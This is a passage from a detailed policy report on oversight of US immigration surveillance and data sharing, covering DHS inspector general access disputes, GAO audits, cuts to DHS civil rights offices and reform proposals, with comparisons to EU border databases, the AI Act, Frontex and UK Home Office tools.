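Most of the cases don't concern mistaken identity. America's Voice, an immigrant advocacy group, quotes ProPublica's finding that agents arrested about 130 of the citizens for allegedly interfering with or assaulting officers. Those arrests may have been unlawful, but the agents didn't necessarily think the people were foreigners. The remaining citizens, at least 40 or so, were held for other reasons.

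No public count exists of how many of the detentions resulted from a wrong face match, an outdated immigration record or a bad address. An agent may stop someone because of their appearance, run a search afterwards and keep holding them because of the result, so even a detailed report may not identify a single cause. The total of 170 is a minimum because many people never go to a reporter or a court. Dividing it by the number of immigration arrests would therefore understate the error rate.

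Citing a 2011 report by Kohli and colleagues, East and colleagues write that about 2% of the people ICE identified for deportation through Secure Communities were citizens. The program used fingerprints, which are much more reliable than a street photograph, so many of these errors probably came from immigration records that didn't show the person's citizenship.

### DHS's evidence for its newer tools

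DHS hasn't published comparable evidence for ELITE, Mobile Fortify or the location data it buys. It publicly defends these tools mainly with usage totals and statements that they produce leads or speed up decisions. There appears to be no public controlled evaluation of whether they increase arrests or reduce mistakes.

The rise in arrests doesn't settle the question, because the administration also spent more money on enforcement and targeted a wider range of people. According to Cox and East, ICE has recently arrested mostly people who were already in police custody or people agents encountered somewhat randomly. Fingerprint sharing helps with the first group. Agents don't need a home address to arrest someone they meet by chance, though they may have used ELITE to choose the neighborhood, as the Oregon testimony suggests.

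ICE could test a tool by giving it to randomly chosen field offices before others. It could then compare how many people with final removal orders each office arrested, how many hours this took, and how often officers visited the wrong home or held a citizen. If ICE counted only arrests, a tool that led officers to arrest more people by mistake would look like a success. Before running the test, ICE would have to start recording its mistakes.

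### Applying the older results to wider sharing

The Secure Communities results may understate the effects of today's data sharing. That program identified people only after police had arrested them, so an immigrant could reduce the risk by avoiding the police. The newer exchanges use records from clinics, tax returns and benefit offices. Food stamp data played no part in Secure Communities, but CMS has sent Medicaid records to ICE, so avoiding Medicaid now is more rational than avoiding food stamps was then. The original estimates may also have been too low, because people in counties that hadn't joined may have heard the news and become afraid too, which would make the difference between counties look smaller.

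There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. Many families were already avoiding public programs by 2023, so a new agreement may have fewer people left to discourage. Alsan and Yang's main estimates are for citizens without a high school diploma, and the effects they found were smaller among people with more education. Courts have blocked or limited several of the new exchanges, whereas Secure Communities operated for years and led to hundreds of thousands of deportations.

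Researchers can't use the design of the county studies for a national database that DHS turns on everywhere at once. The Medicaid injunction offers a partial substitute, because CMS faces tighter limits on sharing data from 22 states than from the other 28. If eligible immigrants left Medicaid faster in the other 28, that would be some evidence that the sharing itself discouraged them. It would be weaker than the evidence from the county studies, because the states that sued differ politically from those that didn't, and many patients probably don't know whether the injunction covers them.

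## Inspectors, auditors and Congress: what they can see and compel

DHS doesn't publish the error counts that researchers would need to judge its newer tools, so the public depends on official bodies that can inspect its systems. Several have a broad right to see records, but few can make DHS change what it does.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| DHS inspector general | All DHS records, with two exceptions | Documents from outside the federal government, by subpoena. It can only recommend changes to DHS. |
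| DHS privacy office | DHS records on the handling of personal data | Documents from outsiders, if the secretary approves the subpoena. It also reviews privacy impact assessments. |
| DHS civil rights office and detention ombudsman | Records and detention facilities relevant to complaints | Nothing. They make recommendations. |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive branch records on counterterrorism | Nothing directly. It can ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders. |
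| GAO | Most federal agency records | It can sue an agency for records, but can only recommend changes. |
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony | Evidence, by subpoena. Congress as a whole can change the law or withhold money. |

### The 11 denials of access

The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) has about 700 employees to oversee a department of about 240,000, according to *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026). Joseph Cuffari, whom President Trump appointed in his first term, has led the office since 2019.

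On March 2, 2026, Cuffari wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office. His letter, DHS OIG's *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (2026), lists 11 denials of access. Six involve immigration or travel data:

- For about ten years, auditors could use ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database, which supported many of their audits. ICE revoked that access on November 19, 2025, at CBP's request.
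- ICE refused access to a second system, Integrated Decision Support, that auditors needed for a review of ICE.
- CBP refused direct access to three systems: BorderStat, which tracks border crossings and inspections; the Unified Immigration Portal, which covers arrests, detentions and releases; and TECS, which holds border screening records.
- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) refused direct access to Secure Flight, its passenger screening database.

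The other five involve intelligence programs and security clearances. Cuffari called one of them "particularly egregious" because it held up a criminal investigation with national security implications. DHS had offered access to a counterintelligence database if investigators revealed details of the case, possibly to people connected with its subjects.

In some cases the agencies offered extracts, or copies of selected records, but Cuffari objected that his staff couldn't check whether an extract was complete or reliable. Suppose auditors want to know how many citizens ICE arrested in a month, and ICE sends them the 12 arrest records that list the person as a US citizen. If officers had wrongly recorded another eight citizens as foreigners and released them two days later without correcting the entry, the extract would omit all eight. An auditor with direct access could look for people whom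 ICE released within days without opening a deportation case, and then check their citizenship elsewhere.

### The two legal grounds for refusal

The Inspector General Act entitles Cuffari's office to all DHS records related to its work, and according to his letter DHS can refuse on only two grounds. One is a law that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits access. The other is the secretary's power to restrict records or stop a review to protect national security or certain other sensitive interests. A secretary who uses this power must notify the inspector general in writing and give reasons. The inspector general must then tell the president and Congress whether he agrees.

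Cuffari wrote that DHS had cited no such act of Congress and that no secretary had ever sent him the written notice. But DHS general counsel James Percival had repeatedly reminded Cuffari's office that the secretary could stop investigations, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). Duckworth called the reminders "tacit threats". Percival replied that neither he nor then-Secretary Kristi Noem had tried to stop anything. He said he had asked for a list of open investigations so that she could consider whether using the power might ever be appropriate.

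Percival said DHS would provide access once the inspector general justified each request, using a test with "six distinct variables". He argued that Cuffari wanted "continuous, unlimited, and real time access to all information systems", which would permit "fishing expeditions", and that complaining to Congress would be in "bad faith". Cuffari denied asking for unlimited access. Noem told a House committee that Cuffari could see anything if he supplied a scoping memo, which sets out what a review covers. DHS gave a narrower explanation in *The Hill*'s report of the hearing, reposted as QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he’s been ‘systematically obstructed’* (2026). It said it requires the memo for classified databases, many of which contain other agencies' secrets.

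DHS has a reasonable case on the classified systems, since officials normally have to show a need to know before they see such records. That argument is much harder to apply to an ICE arrest database that auditors had used for a decade. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, told *The Hill* that inspectors general give notice of audits but that he had never heard of one providing a scoping memo for an investigation. Noem didn't make what may be DHS's best legal argument, that a right to see records doesn't necessarily include a permanent login. Even under that argument, the agencies would have to provide extracts that auditors could verify.

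The dispute predates the current administration. In July 2022, the House Oversight Committee (2022) wrote to the Biden administration about a memo that allegedly encouraged CBP staff to resist the inspector general's requests for access to its systems. Newhouse (2026) reports that in 2024 a panel of inspectors general and other investigators found that Cuffari had abused his authority, mostly in connection with an outside investigation of former employees who had questioned his qualifications. The panel recommended discipline "up to and including removal", but President Biden took no action. Trump kept Cuffari when he fired many other inspectors general in January 2025. The misconduct finding hurts Cuffari's credibility, but the access dispute depends mainly on the law and on dated requests that Congress can check.

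### Whether access returned under Mullin

Trump replaced Noem with Markwayne Mullin in March 2026. Alvarez, Cohen and Williams report in *DHS internal watchdog launches investigation into handling of contracts under Noem, Lewandowski* that Mullin promised at his confirmation hearing to cooperate with the inspector general as the law required. The Daily Beast reports that he later encouraged staff to do the same. In May, FedScoop reported signs that resistance had "somewhat subsided".

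None of these reports says that ICE restored access to the Enforcement Integrated Database. The inspector general has continued to open reviews of ICE, including one in June on deaths in detention, but that doesn't show whether auditors have regained access. The White House's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would significantly cut the inspector general's funding and staff, which could limit the office's work even if DHS restored access to every system.

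### The audit of biometric and personal data

On February 4, 2026, the inspector general announced an audit of how DHS collects, manages, shares and secures biometrics and other personal data for immigration enforcement. The auditors planned to start with ICE and the Office of Biometric Identity Management, which runs IDENT. Days after Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine requested an audit of ICE's surveillance purchases, the inspector general told them that this audit would address a number of their questions (Cuffari, 2026).

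The audit could be the most useful official review of these systems because it covers both data collection and sharing, and checks whether DHS followed the law, regulations and its own policy. The policy check may be weak, though, because DHS removed its department-wide limits on facial recognition before approving Mobile Fortify, and the auditors can't fault the app for violating policies that no longer applied.

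A related review examines how DHS checks whether people it arrests or detains are US citizens. It could provide some of the missing evidence on mistaken detentions. DHS OIG's *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs and Operations* (2026) lists both projects but gives no completion dates, which it says depend partly on resources and access to information.

In April, NBC News reported that the inspector general had paused about 85% of its audits and reviews during a partial government shutdown, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. By late November, the project had listed no result from the biometric audit. An audit of TSA's facial recognition gives a rough idea of how long the work may take. Cuffari (2025) announced that audit on January 21, 2025, and his office published its summary almost 20 months later, on September 15, 2026. At the same pace, the biometric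 audit would come out around the end of September 2027, or later if the shutdown delayed it.

### What the airport audit found

TSA uses cameras at checkpoints to compare a passenger's face with the photograph on their identity document. The fullest account of an audit of this system is a blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026). The auditors found that TSA's routine deletion of passenger data worked. But the vendor could extract images of passports and driver's licenses without TSA's knowledge while troubleshooting and upgrading the machines, and nobody told the passengers. TSA had no policy on this access, no log of when data left the system and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted what it took.

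Each gap has a practical fix. TSA could require approval before a technician extracts an image, record every extraction and check for copies afterwards. It agreed to all three recommendations on the vendor, but one was still "open and unresolved" in September. In inspectors' terms, "unresolved" means the agency and the auditors haven't yet agreed on how to fix the problem. A recommendation can be resolved but still open while the agency carries out the fix.

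The auditors also ran covert tests, whose results are classified, to see whether the technology caught fake documents and people of interest. TSA accepted five of the six recommendations from this part of the audit and rejected one, and two remained unresolved. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), a post by the digital rights group EFF, quotes the public summary as describing a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passenger data. Without the test results, the public can't weigh this weakness against the technology's security benefit.

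Hiding a method for getting past a checkpoint can stop officials from fixing the problem, even though there are good reasons to keep it secret. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified report on covert TSA tests. A key finding in the report was restricted to 13 people across the government, which apparently kept it from TSA. Nearly five months after the report came out, TSA still hadn't submitted its required response.

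A subcontractor had already caused a similar problem at CBP. DHS OIG (2020) found that the company, Perceptics, had copied data from a facial recognition pilot to its own network. A breach then exposed about 184,000 images of travelers, at least 19 of which appeared on the dark web. CBP accepted all three of the audit's recommendations. Six years later, auditors found TSA's vendor taking images without supervision, so the lesson had not spread reliably between DHS agencies. ICE, which relies on outside companies for many of its tools, could check now whether its own contracts let vendors handle data unsupervised.

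In September 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have System Access, OIG Finds* (2026) reported that hundreds of CBP employees and contractors had kept their system access after leaving or changing jobs, which exposed biometric records. CBP has begun to overhaul its access controls (Wilkinson, 2026, *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*). The audit had a quick effect, probably because the remedy was cheap and didn't restrict enforcement. In 2023, by contrast, the inspector general asked ICE to stop using commercial location data until it completed a privacy assessment, and ICE refused.

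### GAO on HART, and GAO's own access problem

GAO's work on HART, the planned replacement for IDENT, shows what an auditor can do over several years. In 2023, GAO criticized the program's management and privacy protections. It found gaps in HART's privacy assessment that left readers unable to tell who might see a particular fingerprint. GAO also kept publishing the program's cost and schedule, which is how Congress and the public know how late the program is.

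HART missed its latest deadline despite those reports. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Cites Shortcomings In Biometric Planning* reports that the inspector general separately found outdated plans and policy gaps in DHS's use of biometrics. DHS also had no plan for moving a CBP face-matching system into the department's main one. Auditors can keep drawing attention to such problems, but they can't supply the engineers or cancel the contract.

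GAO also depends on cooperation. It spent 18 months auditing how the cost-cutting body DOGE handled data at several agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave incomplete information and two, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, didn't engage with the auditors. GAO therefore couldn't tell whether those agencies had protected the public's data. It can sue for records, but lawsuits are slow and risky. In 2002, a judge dismissed its suit against Vice President Dick Cheney over the records of his energy task force.

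An agency that refuses an audit faces few immediate consequences, though it also loses the chance to show that it did nothing wrong. In February 2026, DHS gave GAO enough information to confirm that the department's AI inventory was complete, but that review concerned a document DHS had already published. GAO may have a harder time with its next review at the department. *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO plans to examine a hack of a DHS network and is expected to find that DHS was late in telling Congress.

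### The civil rights and privacy offices

People who believe DHS has violated their rights can complain to its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. Before 2025, the office handled about 3,000 complaints a year and advised DHS on policy. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman received about 11,000 complaints a year and inspected detention centers. A third office, the Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman, helped people who had problems with USCIS.

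On March 21, 2025, DHS told nearly all the employees of these three offices that it was eliminating their jobs. By December, the civil rights office had gone from 147 staff, including contractors, to about 30, the detention ombudsman from 118 to five, and the USCIS ombudsman from 40 to two. A DHS spokesperson said the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles".

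The civil rights office had 778 complaints under investigation or awaiting review at the time of the cuts. Some alleged that ICE and CBP chose targets by race, language or protected speech, a pattern an investigator could look for in face-scan records. DHS told a court in February 2026 that the office had issued no recommendation memos since the cuts. If a complainant has left ICE custody, the offices now record the complaint without opening an investigation, so deporting someone can end an inquiry into how ICE found and treated them.

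The offices had serious weaknesses before the cuts. The civil rights office had told advocates that it didn't investigate about 70% of the complaints it received, and DHS could ignore its recommendations. These weaknesses support the criticism that the offices weren't very effective, but they are a reason to repair the offices. They also conflict with DHS's claim that the offices were a major obstacle to enforcement.

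Groups that relied on the offices sued. DHS officials told the court that they weren't dissolving the offices, which would have required an act of Congress. The case was still pending in March 2026, according to Isacson and colleagues. The detention ombudsman's office then closed, and DHS told ABC News (2026) that the closure resulted from the appropriations bill Congress passed about the end of April.

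The DHS privacy office has a more direct role in overseeing surveillance, because it reviews privacy impact assessments. Its failures can be harder to see, since no complainant is waiting for an answer. In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board finished a six-year review of TSA's facial recognition. They found that the DHS chief privacy officer had never carried out a compliance review that DHS policy required, and that none was scheduled.

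The board is an independent agency that Congress created to examine counterterrorism programs. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only one member. The board needs three for a quorum, which is presumably why the TSA report came from its staff. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that July. Even a full board would have had trouble examining most of ICE's address searches, because its authority covers efforts to prevent terrorism, not ordinary deportation.

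### What members of Congress can do

A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party normally controls that power. Other members can write letters, ask questions at hearings and publicize what they learn. After Cuffari's complaint, the Senate homeland security committee told Percival it was investigating, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, signed the notice, but he can't issue a subpoena alone.

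DHS can answer a letter from a member of Congress without revealing much. Senator Markey and Representative Frost, both Democrats, separately asked ICE whether DHS had built a database of "domestic terrorists" (Markey and Frost 2026). ICE avoided Markey's question and told Frost that it had no database of protesters. Both replies could be accurate even if such a database exists under another description. The two members could usefully follow up by asking which systems store photographs taken at protests and who can search them.

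Personal influence sometimes works better than formal oversight. Axios' *When Mullin's friends in Congress call, DHS answers* (2026) reports that Secretary Mullin, a former senator, paused traffic stops by ICE agents after personal appeals. A call can produce results faster than an audit, but it leaves no public findings and depends on the caller knowing the secretary.

Members also receive disclosures from government employees. In September 2026, Senator Padilla's office (2026) sent California's attorney general an anonymous whistleblower's account of a USCIS project to find "unlawful voters". The whistleblower alleges that officers had to investigate 40 people a day, about 12 minutes each, using data augmented with what was called "supplemental magic", and that managers pressed officers to enter law enforcement records that were likely false into TECS. These claims are unproven, and the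 inspector general's office, which is best placed to test them, may be unable to examine the records directly because TECS is one of the systems CBP had closed to its staff. California can investigate possible violations of state law, though federal officers may claim immunity for official acts.

### Proposed reforms and the objections to them

Just Security's *How Secretary Mullin Can Reform DHS* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, puts the inspector general's independence first. Mullin could restore the inspector general's access to the databases without new legislation. Giving auditors read-only accounts and logging their searches could address DHS's concern about fishing expeditions. The logs would have to stay outside the agency under review, or officials there could use them to find out whom the inspector general was investigating.

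Mackler's proposal to suspend any system that lacks a completed privacy assessment is stricter. ICE would probably object, as it did over location data, that suspension would leave gaps in active investigations. A short emergency waiver with a fixed end date would answer that objection. Officials might also rush out a thin assessment to keep a tool running, so a reviewer would need the power to reject bad assessments. The DHS privacy office would be poorly placed to do that if its chief answers to the secretary who wants the tool.

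The privacy board's staff recommended independent public audits of TSA's facial recognition and tests of its accuracy across demographic groups before deployment. Agencies can object that publishing weaknesses helps people evade detection, which justifies withholding a particular camera's blind spots but not an overall false match rate. They can also object that laboratory tests don't reproduce field conditions, which is a reason to add field tests. Auditors would need protection from the agency that pays them, for example through a contract with GAO.

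The Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025 would limit how long TSA keeps passenger data and guarantee an identity check without facial recognition at every checkpoint. It has supporters in both parties but has not left committee, and, like the Mobile Fortify bills, it will soon lapse unless Congress passes it. It would not restrict ICE's use of face scans on the street.

Telling people that an agency has searched or shared their data would help them correct mistakes, but immediate notice could warn someone ICE is trying to arrest. Notice could instead be delayed, as it is under wiretap law. Investigators generally have to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the surveillance ends, and a judge can allow more time. For a bulk transfer such as the Medicaid files, CMS could notify everyone whose records it sent, except particular people whose cases ICE identified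 as requiring secrecy. Contacting millions of people would be expensive, but the expense would also give agencies a reason to share fewer records.

Finally, Congress could let anyone harmed by unlawful sharing sue, whatever their immigration status. Tax law already goes further than the Privacy Act. A taxpayer can generally claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, unless officials acted on a mistaken but good-faith reading of the law. If everyone affected by the IRS's 47,289 disclosures to ICE sued and won, the government would owe at least $47 million.

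The possible size of such awards is also the main objection to them, because taxpayers would pay them and officials might refuse lawful requests to avoid the risk. A cap on total damages would reduce that problem. But a right to sue would do little for most people who never learn that an agency shared their data, unless Congress also required notice.

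## How the European Union and the United Kingdom govern the same practices

The European Union and the United Kingdom have some of the protections that reformers want Congress to add. Their data protection laws cover people of any nationality, and their regulators can order a public body to stop using personal data. The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU and the UK also share migrants' data on a large scale, often under laws that expressly allow it.

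### How the EU joins its databases

The EU has six large databases on borders, migration and crime:

- The Schengen Information System holds alerts on wanted and missing people, stolen property and entry bans.
- The Visa Information System holds visa applications.
- Eurodac holds data on asylum seekers and people who crossed a border irregularly.
- The Entry/Exit System (EES) records short visits by people from outside the EU.
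- ETIAS will hold advance travel permits for visitors who don't need a visa. It was due to start in autumn 2026, according to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026).
- ECRIS-TCN will show which EU countries have convicted a particular foreigner.

Laws passed in 2019 require these databases to work together. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs them, describes five main components. A search portal lets an official send one query to every database they are allowed to use. A shared biometric matching service converts fingerprints and faces into templates and compares them across databases. The Common Identity Repository keeps one file per person, with names, birth date and travel documents. It draws on all the databases except the Schengen Information System, according to Biometric Update's *EU launches interoperable biometric matching service for border control*. A separate repository holds anonymized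 data for reports and statistics. The Multiple-Identity Detector links records that may describe the same person.

For example, suppose a woman gets a visa as Leila Haddad, marries, and returns as Leila Mansour with a new passport. Her fingerprints match but her names don't, so the detector creates a yellow link, which an official has to investigate. The official turns the link white after finding that the woman has a legitimate reason for using both names, or red after finding fraud. A green link means the records belong to two different people.

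A mistaken red link could affect how officials across Europe treat her, but EU law generally requires them to tell her about it unless doing so would endanger security or an investigation. ICE does not notify people when its software links their records, and no public rule requires its officers to resolve a doubtful link before acting on it.

Police investigating serious crimes first learn only whether the repository has a match, and must then apply for access to the underlying record. This protects the record's details, but a match in Eurodac alone suggests that the person sought asylum.

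The matching service has operated since 2025 and will contain about 400 million templates, according to Identity Week's *EU launches Shared Biometric Matching Service to boost security and migration management*. The portal and the repository followed on June 12, 2026. The EU connected its databases before it had finished the identity detector, the tool for sorting out conflicting identities. The detector was still under development in March, according to Biometric Update's *eu-LISA positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026), and eu-LISA expects the whole system to be fully operational by 2027.

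### The Entry/Exit System and Eurodac

The Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for people who may stay up to 90 days in any 180. It started in October 2025 and has covered all external borders of the Schengen area since April 10, 2026 (Wahl, 2026, *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*). The Schengen area is made up of 29 countries that have generally abolished border checks between them. Visitors who don't need a visa give four fingerprints and a face image, which the system keeps for three years. *Entry/Exit System* (2025) counted at least three major outages in the system's first months.

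By April the EES had registered more than 52 million crossings and over 27,000 refusals of entry, almost 700 of them for security reasons, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*. The Connexion's *EES* reports that refusals later reached 44,000. These totals don't show how much the system improved border control, because guards using stamps also refused people. The nearly 7,000 refusals of people who would have overstayed are better evidence, since software can add up past visits more reliably than an officer reading stamps. The EES can also identify people who have overstayed, but it doesn't record home addresses, so it is much less useful than ELITE for planning arrests.

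The EU has widened the purpose of its Eurodac database, which it created to determine which country should handle an asylum claim. It later opened the database to police and now also uses it to control irregular migration. The EU's 2024 rules lowered the minimum age for taking biometrics from 14 to six and added face images. The new system began operating in June 2026. Officials have seven days to carry out identity, health and security checks on new arrivals and enter their biometrics and copies of their travel documents, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*.

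One reason for including younger children is to help find those who go missing or are trafficked. Fingerprints or a photograph could identify a child who is too young or too frightened to give a name. But children's faces change quickly, and NIST found that false matches are generally more common among the very young, so officials should be especially cautious about a match to an old photograph of a child.

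### The AI Act's rules on migration

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to its risk. The European Commission lists four high-risk uses in migration:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessments of the risk a traveler or migrant poses
- help with deciding asylum, visa and residence applications
- systems that detect or identify people, apart from checks of travel documents

Developers of high-risk systems must test them, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess how using a system will affect fundamental rights. These rules could apply to tools that EU agencies are now building. Statewatch's *Cop out* reports that eu-LISA is developing software to profile travelers, and that the EU's asylum agency is developing a tool to help identify applicants' nationality from their speech.

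The Act has an exemption similar to the one DHS used for ELITE. A listed system isn't high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk of harm. But the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people. Profiling includes automated assessments of a person's location or movements, so ELITE's address scores would probably qualify as profiling. It is less clear whether finding addresses would fall under any of the four listed uses.

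The Act has no ban specific to migration, but several of its general bans are relevant. Nobody may build a face database by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built much of its collection. Authorities may not infer someone's race or religion from biometrics, or predict crime from a personality profile alone. The Act also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but the restriction doesn't cover border control areas and might not apply to an officer who photographs one person with a phone. Lie detectors are still allowed at the border where other laws permit them.

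The Act requires public bodies to register their high-risk systems, but police and migration uses go into a non-public section of the register (Springlex, 2024). The United States is more open about this. DHS's AI inventory has serious gaps, but it showed the public that ICE had deployed Mobile Fortify before finishing the impact assessment. In the EU, only officials with access to the non-public section could learn of a similar case from the register.

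Most of the high-risk rules are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a law dated July 24 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for migration uses will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI components of the large EU databases have until December 31, 2030, to comply if they enter service before August 2, 2027, under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Eurodac's face matching could therefore operate for more than four years before it has to meet the high-risk requirements. The bans and the databases' own privacy rules apply in the meantime.

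A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog criticizes the high-risk list for omitting software that forecasts migration, which the European Parliament wanted to include. Governments can use such forecasts to prepare shelter or to stop people before they arrive. The analysis also argues that the Act doesn't cover software that follows rules written by people. If so, much of the software that sorts immigration cases would fall outside the Act, however much it affects those cases.

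### The Frontex reprimand

Frontex, the EU border agency, interviews people soon after they cross the border and asks about their route and the smugglers who helped them. It passed what they said about other people to Europol, the EU police agency. Solomon's *Frontex unlawfully shared thousands of people's personal data with Europol* (2025) reports that this affected more than 13,000 people between 2016 and 2023. From 2020 to 2022, Frontex sent 4,397 interview reports, from which Europol processed data on 937 suspects.

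The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU agencies, audited Frontex's interviews in October 2022. The law allowed Frontex to share a suspect's data only if Europol strictly needed it, but Frontex was sending the data without checking whether Europol did. The auditors found that Frontex treated anyone mentioned in an interview as a suspect, including people the interviewee had only heard of. A month after the audit began, a Frontex official told the European Parliament that the agency assessed each transfer case by case.

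Frontex stopped the transfers within days of the audit report in May 2023. The EDPS (2025) called the breach severe but issued only a reprimand, on January 8, 2025, because Frontex had already stopped. The EDPS can also ban an activity, take an agency to court or impose fines, but it can't fine an agency more than €500,000 a year, a small sum for one with a budget of nearly €1 billion.

Because of the intervention, Frontex now shares personal data only in response to specific requests, and it had approved four of 18 by May 2025. This low approval rate is strong evidence that the earlier automatic transfers included many people whose data Europol didn't need, although the new requests may not be typical of the old reports.

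The EDPS has had less success with the data Europol already holds. Frontex formally notified Europol of the unlawful transfers in January 2025, which obliged Europol to identify the data and then erase or restrict it. When Solomon asked whether it would delete anything, Europol answered that the reprimand didn't make its own use of the data unlawful.

The case of Helena Maleno shows why deletion matters. Maleno, who alerts rescuers to migrants in distress at sea, appeared in three Frontex reports from 2015 and 2016 that linked her to smuggling. Spanish police got the reports from a Europol database and passed their file on her to Morocco. In 2017, a Spanish prosecutor found no crime, but Maleno still stood trial in Morocco, where a judge asked about the reports. The court acquitted her in 2019.

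### The UK tool that recommends cases for action

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration cases its staff should act on, and how. IPIC began as a pilot in 2016. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), based partly on documents obtained under freedom-of-information law, describes the process. IPIC applies fixed rules to data including nationality, criminal record, health markers and GPS tracking. A manager assigns the resulting recommendations to caseworkers, who accept or reject them. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that IPIC covered about 41,000 people facing removal.

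Caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. If an explanation takes three minutes, rejecting 20 recommendations adds an hour of work. Privacy International argues that this encourages staff to approve recommendations without proper scrutiny. The Home Office replies that it has no targets for acceptances, and that an accepted action takes place only once someone enters it in the main case system. That step is a safeguard only if the person entering the action reconsiders the case. Publishing how often staff reject recommendations, and how often a second reviewer disagrees with them, would help settle whether staff scrutinise recommendations properly.

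The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection and freedom-of-information law in the UK, had to issue a formal notice before the Home Office answered its questions about the missing documents. The Home Office then released more material. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) allowed the Home Office to withhold the rest because people could use the selection criteria to avoid enforcement. That is a reasonable ground for withholding detailed criteria, but a weaker one for withholding the kinds of action the tool recommends.

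On August 18, 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using IPIC. Its complaint alleges that the Home Office doesn't tell people about the tool, reuses data collected for other purposes and may be letting software make the decisions. UK law restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Parliament loosened those limits in 2025, but they remain stricter for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO had already accepted in the freedom-of-information case that IPIC only makes recommendations, which may make the allegation about automated decisions harder to prove. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

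### The ICO's decision on GPS tags

In a separate pilot, the Home Office put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 people who had entered the UK without permission and were on immigration bail. It wanted to know whether tags would help it stay in contact with asylum seekers and offer an alternative to detention. The ICO (2024) found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how the tags intruded on people's privacy, shown that constant tracking was necessary, or told people clearly how it would use their data.

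The ICO raised the pilot with the Home Office in August 2022 but did not issue its enforcement notice until March 1, 2024, more than two months after the pilot ended. The notice ordered the Home Office to improve its policies and privacy information for the location data it still held, but not to delete that data. The ICO also warned that tracking people on the same basis again would be unlawful. The decision may deter a repeat, but it came too late to protect people in the pilot while they wore the tags. The ICO can order an organization to stop using data and can impose large fines, though it has generally avoided fining public bodies.

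The Home Office also used an automated tool to review whether people should keep their ankle tags or switch to handheld trackers. A "harm score" set the minimum time on an ankle tag. The Home Office said it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it made reviews more efficient. But Privacy International obtained a Home Office letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation in one person's case.

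### Patient addresses and the Home Office

The UK case most like the Medicaid agreement ended differently. From January 2014 to November 2016, the Home Office made 16,689 requests to the National Health Service (NHS) to trace people, according to HSJ, a health care journal. A successful request returned details such as the person's last known address and family doctor, but no medical records. In the first 11 months of 2016, 8,127 requests led to 5,854 people being traced, according to Guardian reporting cited by EIN, an immigration law information service. An agreement signed in 2016 formalized the practice from January 1, 2017, according to the government's *Information requests from the Home Office to NHS Digital* (2017).

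NHS Digital, which then held the records, relied on a law that let it disclose information to help investigate crime, and many immigration violations are crimes in the UK. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), NHS Digital's chair, Noel Gordon, said the agency was obliged to disclose the data. The committee's chair corrected him, saying the law allowed NHS Digital to share data but also left it free to refuse. Under its guidance, the agency released data to police only for serious crimes but applied a lower standard to immigration requests. Its chief executive defended this by citing a court ruling that addresses are less confidential than other patient data, and said she didn't believe the agency had consulted professional medical ethicists.

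Gordon called the evidence that the sharing kept people away from doctors "bad science". Paul Williams, a committee member, asked whether NHS Digital had demanded equally strong statistical evidence of the harm from uncontrolled immigration. Gordon didn't say that it had. Weak evidence of harm can justify more research, but it can't show that sharing is worth the risk to patients.

Wired-Gov's *NHS Digital failing to uphold patient interest* (2018) reports that the committee criticized NHS Digital in April 2018. By then the Migrants' Rights Network had won permission to challenge the agreement in court. The government was also under pressure from the Windrush scandal, in which it had wrongly treated long-settled residents, many from the Caribbean, as unlawful immigrants. In May it limited the sharing to foreign offenders sentenced to at least 12 months in prison, and in November it withdrew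 the agreement. Political pressure and the pending lawsuit led to the change without a final court ruling.

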